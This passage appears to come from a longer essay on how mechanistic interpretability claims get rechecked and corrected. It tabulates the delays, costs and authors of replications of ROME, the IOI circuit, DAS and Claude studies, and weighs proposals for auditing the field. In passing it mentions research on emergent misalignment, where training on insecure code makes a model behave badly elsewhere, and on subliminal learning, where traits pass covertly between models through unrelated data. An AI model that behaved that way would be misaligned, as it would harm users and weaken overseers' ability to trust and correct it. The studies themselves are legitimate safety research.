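Suppose an audit flags 30% of studies and catches 77% of the faulty ones, roughly the share of the judges' issues that MechEvalAgent caught. About 35% of the studies are actually faulty if the audit wrongly flags 5% of sound studies, but only about 18% are if it wrongly flags 20%. Bai and colleagues could not measure *f* because they had no set of studies known to be sound. Researchers could estimate both *s* and *f* by planting errors in some carefully checked repositories and leaving others alone, much as Liu and Chen planted false mechanisms in models.

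Larger replication efforts have not reported a failure rate either. Second Look Research, a group that reruns AI safety studies, held a replication fellowship in the summer of 2026. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, the group reports incomplete code and settings that differed from the published ones, but not how many studies failed.

Even a well-calibrated audit would count only the errors its checklist covers. ROME's published numbers held up, and the problem with its conclusion appeared only when Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact. MechEvalAgent's checklist doesn't require a new test of that kind.

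Auditing one study at a time can also miss conflicts between studies. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. Either of the first two papers could have passed a checklist on its own. Lan and colleagues want shared standards for auditing the field, but warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. They propose a public platform where researchers could attach replications, criticisms and negative results to a paper at any time. They also want auditing systems that evaluate a claim by tracing the assumptions, experiments and other claims it depends on.

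## What the corrections cost, how long they took and whether they were taken up

The rechecks in the earlier sections differ widely in speed, cost and authorship. A simple measure of speed is the time from the first posting of a claim to the first posting of its recheck. Meng, Bau and colleagues first posted the ROME paper on 10 February 2022 as *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, and later changed its title. Wang and colleagues posted the IOI circuit on 1 November 2022. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, which introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), followed on 5 March 2023.

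| Claim | Recheck | Delay | Model in the recheck | Hardware, if known | Who did the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's board is not linear (October 2022) | Nanda (March 2023) | 5 months | Othello-GPT | – | One researcher, later joined by an original author |
| Tracing a fact shows where to edit it, Meng and colleagues (February 2022) | Hase and colleagues (January 2023) | 11 months | GPT-J, GPT-2 XL | One 48 GB card | Google Research and the University of North Carolina |
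| DAS finds directions that a model uses (March 2023) | Makelov and colleagues (November 2023) | Nearly 9 months | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL | – | Two research fellows and Nanda |
| Some DAS results are illusions, Makelov and colleagues (November 2023) | Wu and colleagues (January 2024) | 8 weeks | GPT-2 small | One 12 GB card | Stanford group that developed DAS |
| The IOI circuit explains 87% of the behaviour, Wang and colleagues (November 2022) | Miller and colleagues (July 2024) | 20 months | GPT-2 small | – | One researcher at the non-profit FAR AI, two independents |
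| Claude 3 Sonnet has readable, steerable features (2024) | Ronge and colleagues (2026) | About 2 years | Llama 3.1 8B | – | Outside researchers |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes (March 2025) | Jacopin (September 2026) | 18 months | Four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters | One 16 GB consumer card | One researcher at a French company |
| Claude can report injected thoughts (October 2025) | Null result on Llama (2026) | Under a year | Llama 3.1 405B | Eight rented data-centre cards | One independent researcher |

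Some of these figures overstate how long a claim went unexamined. The critics of DAS had described the effect in a shorter online post before their paper came out, and Jacopin cites other groups that had already looked for rhyme planning in open models. Miller and colleagues call the IOI circuit the most studied circuit in language models, so the 20 months measure only how long their particular test of its score took to appear.

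The reply on DAS was quick partly because its authors already knew the criticism. The rhyme recheck could not be done until cross-layer transcoders were public, and five of Jacopin's seven setups used a collection that he dates to 2026.

### Computing time and working time

Computing power explains little of the delay. Wu and colleagues could train a DAS direction in less than a minute. Hase and colleagues needed about twelve hours on one GPU to trace their 652 facts and eight to edit them with ROME, which would cost about $20 at an assumed rental price of a dollar an hour. The Llama 405B test cost more, and its author reduced the model's precision to save money. Other people had paid the larger computing bills for training the models and the public collections of transcoders.

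How long a recheck takes depends on what the checker sets out to do. Joseph Miller, who led the IOI recheck, has written that repeating an experiment is usually straightforward if its authors have shared their code, but that reimplementing it exactly takes a great deal of time and often earns little reward. He did it mostly because he was building AutoCircuit, a software library that was useful in its own right. He also says that, in his experience, many AI safety papers contain important bugs and poor design decisions, and that mostly nobody notices them, though he gives no count.

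Jacopin gives an example from his own work. An earlier version of his code found rhyme features active at the last token of the prompt, but it read the model's activations from the wrong place, after the MLP layer. When he read them from the place the transcoder was trained on, the features' activations were exactly zero. The faulty code ran without crashing and produced a plausible result, and anyone who reran it would have got the same one.

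Jacopin found a second fault by running a control. He copied activations between two prompts at a position where the prompts were still identical, so the copy should have changed nothing. In an earlier version it did, which led him to a defect in the code. He also checked his transcoder software against circuit-tracer, the public library for drawing circuit graphs, and all 90 of the top features he compared matched. Hardware costs reflect little of this work, but without it a cheap experiment can produce a wrong correction.

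Other researchers describe much faster replications. One spent three hours repeating parts of a paper on subliminal learning on the day it came out. In subliminal learning, one model passes traits to another through apparently unrelated training data. The same researcher had also repeated an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it behave badly in other settings. The effect remained after the researcher removed every training example that contained "chmod 777", a command that gives all users full access to a file.

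These accounts are compatible with Miller's. The three-hour replication covered only parts of a paper, and both experiments involve training a model and examining its output. The experimenter does not have to choose which activation to read or what to overwrite it with, and those choices caused much of the trouble with circuits.

A fast rerun of the original experiments would also have missed some of the corrections in the table. Repeating the ROME experiments, for example, would only have confirmed the published averages. Hase and colleagues had to think of comparing tracing and editing results for each fact, and the table doesn't include the time it took to come up with that idea.

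### Who does the checking

The people who did the rechecks ranged from newcomers to developers of the methods being tested. Makelov and Lange, who worked with Nanda, were fellows of MATS, which trains people for AI safety research under experienced mentors. The introspection test on Llama 405B and the rhyme study each had a single author. Large laboratories also took part. Three of the four people behind the fact-editing recheck were affiliated with Google Research, and two of the five who compared SAE features with ordinary classifiers had helped build Google DeepMind's SAE collection.

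Original authors also often helped with the correction. Atticus Geiger led the work that introduced DAS and co-wrote the reply defending it, which rejects the term "interpretability illusion". He also co-wrote the version of the critique that Makelov and colleagues published at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, which has the term in its title. Miller and colleagues thank Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the IOI circuit, for helping them understand and reproduce his later study of automatic circuit discovery.

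Such help saves the checker weeks of guessing at undocumented choices. It also means many of these rechecks come from a small community whose members advise one another, so the rechecks are less independent than they look from the list of institutions.

Conferences do reward some of this work. NeurIPS, another leading conference, gave Hase and colleagues a spotlight in 2023, a distinction for selected papers. But their study went beyond replication and reported a surprising new result. A researcher who only confirms one figure in someone else's paper has much less to submit.

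Lan and colleagues argue that checking takes time and money, that researchers have deadlines for new papers, and that "cleaning work" brings little prestige or career benefit, especially if it concerns only a small part of a paper. They did not survey researchers, but Miller's account of his own motives is consistent with their argument. Companies may do some of the checking for commercial reasons. One start-up has considered replicating papers as a benchmark for its automated research system and as marketing.

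Jacopin wrote his study for a reproducibility track, which sets aside room for rechecks. He did the larger rerun because reviewers objected to his earlier version, which had sampled only 20 lines per condition from one prompt. That was too few to distinguish a success rate near zero from any other rate below 40%.

### Whether later work uses the corrections

A correction has little value if researchers go on citing the original claim without it. Textbooks and surveys are one place to check whether corrections have been taken up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a model's internal computations, and gives many of the criticisms their own sections. It covers the instability of SAE features between training runs, the problem of several explanations fitting one network, control tasks for probes, and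 ways to validate what models report about themselves. It also proposes a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims.

The treatment of facts has changed less. Causal tracing belongs to the work on locating knowledge, and the review lists "Knowledge Editing via Localisation" among the safety applications of interpretability. It still pairs locating facts with editing them, more than three years after Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing gives almost no indication of which layer to edit. The pairing is defensible because later work found that a different way of locating facts can make edits more thorough. But some new editing methods still choose their layers by causal tracing.

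Barez and colleagues also publish notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods they survey. The notebooks make it easier for newcomers to start checking claims, but they could also help old conclusions spread, because the original numbers usually reproduce even when the claim based on them has been weakened, as happened with ROME and the IOI circuit.

Reference lists give a more direct test, though a small one. Miller and colleagues cite the original DAS paper and its critique, but not the reply. They also cite the ROME paper by Meng and colleagues, but not the recheck by Hase and colleagues. Lan and colleagues make the same omission, citing the ROME paper for activation patching, their main example of a method with pitfalls. Since their subject is how to audit interpretability research, one might have expected them to cite the recheck.

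Neither omission is an error, because both teams cite the ROME paper for its patching technique, and the recheck disputed a conclusion drawn from that technique. A simple citation count would miss this difference. A more useful measure would be the share of papers relying on the disputed conclusion, such as those that trace facts to decide where to edit, that also cite the recheck. Two reference lists aren't enough to estimate that share.

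Readers can't learn about the later rechecks from the original papers. Wang and colleagues haven't revised their preprint since posting it in November 2022, so it doesn't cover the 2024 recheck of the 87% figure. Meng and colleagues last revised the ROME preprint on 13 January 2023, the month in which its recheck appeared. The rechecks have changed more, and Heap and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald, and Jacopin all revised theirs to claim less.

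Signs of change are clearer in how some researchers design experiments. Jacopin took his random controls from the approach that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. Besides steering with random features, he ran the whole procedure on versions of Gemma that had learned nothing. Steering multiplied the probability of the chosen word by almost ten million in the trained model, but by at most 3.5 with random weights and 99 with the trained weights shuffled.

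He also declared his criteria in advance. One was that random steering should raise the word's probability less than tenfold, and only Gemma met it. In the other models, the chosen words were common ones such as "that", which almost any disturbance makes more likely. He reported the failure and compared absolute probabilities instead, and the chosen features still stood out in Gemma and Llama. Because he had declared the original criterion before seeing the data, readers can more easily see that he changed the test and judge his reason.

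Users of DAS have also begun to ask what a successful patch means. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) applied DAS to three language models that had to judge whether sums were correct, and found a subspace that could steer wrong judgements towards right ones. It then trained two probes and tested them on new examples. The probe for the model's upcoming answer was always right, but the probe for whether the sum was correct did no better than chance. The subspace therefore carried the model's leaning towards an answer. A researcher who stopped at the successful patch would have thought the subspace represented whether the sum was correct.

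This failure differs from the one that Makelov and colleagues described, since here the model may well use the subspace. But the remedy is again to add a second kind of evidence to the patch. Both this study and Jacopin's come from people who study how reliable the methods are, so they are the most likely to have read the corrections. We can learn little from the two studies about researchers who only want to use a circuit or a feature.

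Miller and colleagues asked anyone who reports a circuit score to describe the procedure precisely, including the ablation, and to look at the worst cases as well as the average. Lan and colleagues now list similar advice in their proposed guidelines, such as trying several sets of prompts and running each method on a random baseline. Researchers can find advice more easily in a guideline than in one paper's conclusion. To find out whether they follow it, someone would have to compare how papers from before and after 2024 describe their ablations.

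### A place for small results

Many checks are never written up as papers. For example, the researcher who ran the test without "chmod 777" mentioned it in a Twitter comment and did little else to publicise it. Lan and colleagues argue that such results are scattered over social media, forums, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find them and where they may disappear. They cite a 2025 post in which Lucy Farnik, one of Heap's co-authors, calls another researcher's view of "our recent paper" likely true, a comment that someone reading only the paper would not see.

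Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for what they call continuous reviewing, which would supplement peer review. It would collect these results next to the claims they concern, and would also accept unfinished experiments for others to continue. Journals for negative results and archives for data already exist, but they want a community that keeps returning to the same claims.

The platform would credit people by name for small contributions, to make contributing worth a researcher's time. A profile would list someone's reviews, replications and negative results, much like a programmer's portfolio of public code. People could also review anonymously. Checking a single figure could help someone's career if employers and universities came to value these profiles, but the platform couldn't ensure that they would.

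The proposal also addresses the unchanged preprints. If an assumption behind a claim failed, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people who follow it. When Hase and colleagues posted their recheck of ROME in January 2023, such a system could have notified everyone who had built on the original conclusion. Lan and colleagues suggest that software could estimate how far each doubt should lower confidence in a claim, with people making the final judgement. The estimate would be only as good as the recorded assumptions, and researchers making a claim often don't notice what they are assuming.

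The platform does not yet have users. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would depend on active participation, and they plan to test interest with surveys and workshops. It could fail because its first contributors would not yet have an audience, which is also why replications are scarce. But researchers already run small checks and mention them in passing, and the platform would only need to make posting them as easy as writing a comment.

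### Why the record gives no correction rate

In most of the table's rows, the recheck weakened the claim in some way. But the record is incomplete in two ways, so the table doesn't show that most interpretability claims are weak.

Researchers don't publish all rechecks, and the decision may depend on the result. Let *e* be the share of rechecked claims that turn out weaker, *a* the chance that a researcher publishes such a result, and *b* the chance that a researcher publishes a confirmation. The share of weakened claims among the published rechecks is

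$$\frac{ea}{ea + (1-e)b}$$

If 20% of rechecked claims turn out weaker, and researchers publish 80% of those results but only 10% of confirmations, then about 67% of published rechecks will report a weaker claim (0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08)). These numbers are invented, but the misalignment test is a real example of a confirmation that was not publicised.

The bias could also make failed replications look rarer than they are. A researcher who fails to find an effect may suspect a bug and give up, while one who finds it can write a tutorial or a blog post about it. If researchers published 20% of the failures and 40% of the confirmations, a true failure rate of 20% would appear as 11%. Nobody knows either publication rate, so the published share of failures can't be corrected for this bias.

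Publishing every recheck would not close the second gap, because nobody knows how many claims have never been rechecked. If researchers recheck ten of 100 claims and find seven weaker, anywhere from 7 to 97 of the 100 could be weak. The rechecked claims may also be more or less reliable than the rest, because researchers prefer to recheck claims that are famous, that they doubt or that they can test with public tools.

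To measure how often claims fail, someone would have to draw them at random from a complete list, recheck each one and publish every result. Doing this for a few dozen papers would give a rough figure. Whoever did it would also have to define failure, since the ROME and IOI numbers were reproducible and the dispute was about what they meant.

### What openness contributed

All the rechecks in the table used open-weight models, but some may not have depended on them. Hase and colleagues had the support of Google Research and could probably have run a similar experiment without a public model. Other corrections began as arguments that didn't require downloading a model. Makelov and colleagues used a network of three hidden units and some arithmetic to show that a patch can mislead, and Wu and colleagues used the same network to argue against them.

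An argument can only show that a method might fail, so researchers had to run experiments on GPT-2 small to find out whether DAS does fail in a language model. Openness mattered most afterwards, when Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the other team's public code and got nearly the same numbers. The two sides could then argue about what the numbers meant. If the first experiment had used a private model, they would also have had to argue about whether to believe it.

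The table does not show that claims about open models were rechecked sooner. Researchers took 5, 11 and 20 months to recheck the claims about Othello-GPT, facts and the IOI circuit, which all concern open models, and between under a year and about two years to recheck the three claims about Claude. The comparison means little because there are so few cases and the tests were so different. A clearer difference is that researchers could examine the open models the claims were about, but had to use other models to recheck the claims about Claude.

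Public access to a model also did not guarantee that anyone would recheck claims about it. GPT-2 small was already public when Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit, and it runs on a laptop. Even so, the recheck of the circuit's score came 20 months later, from someone who needed the code for a library he was building.
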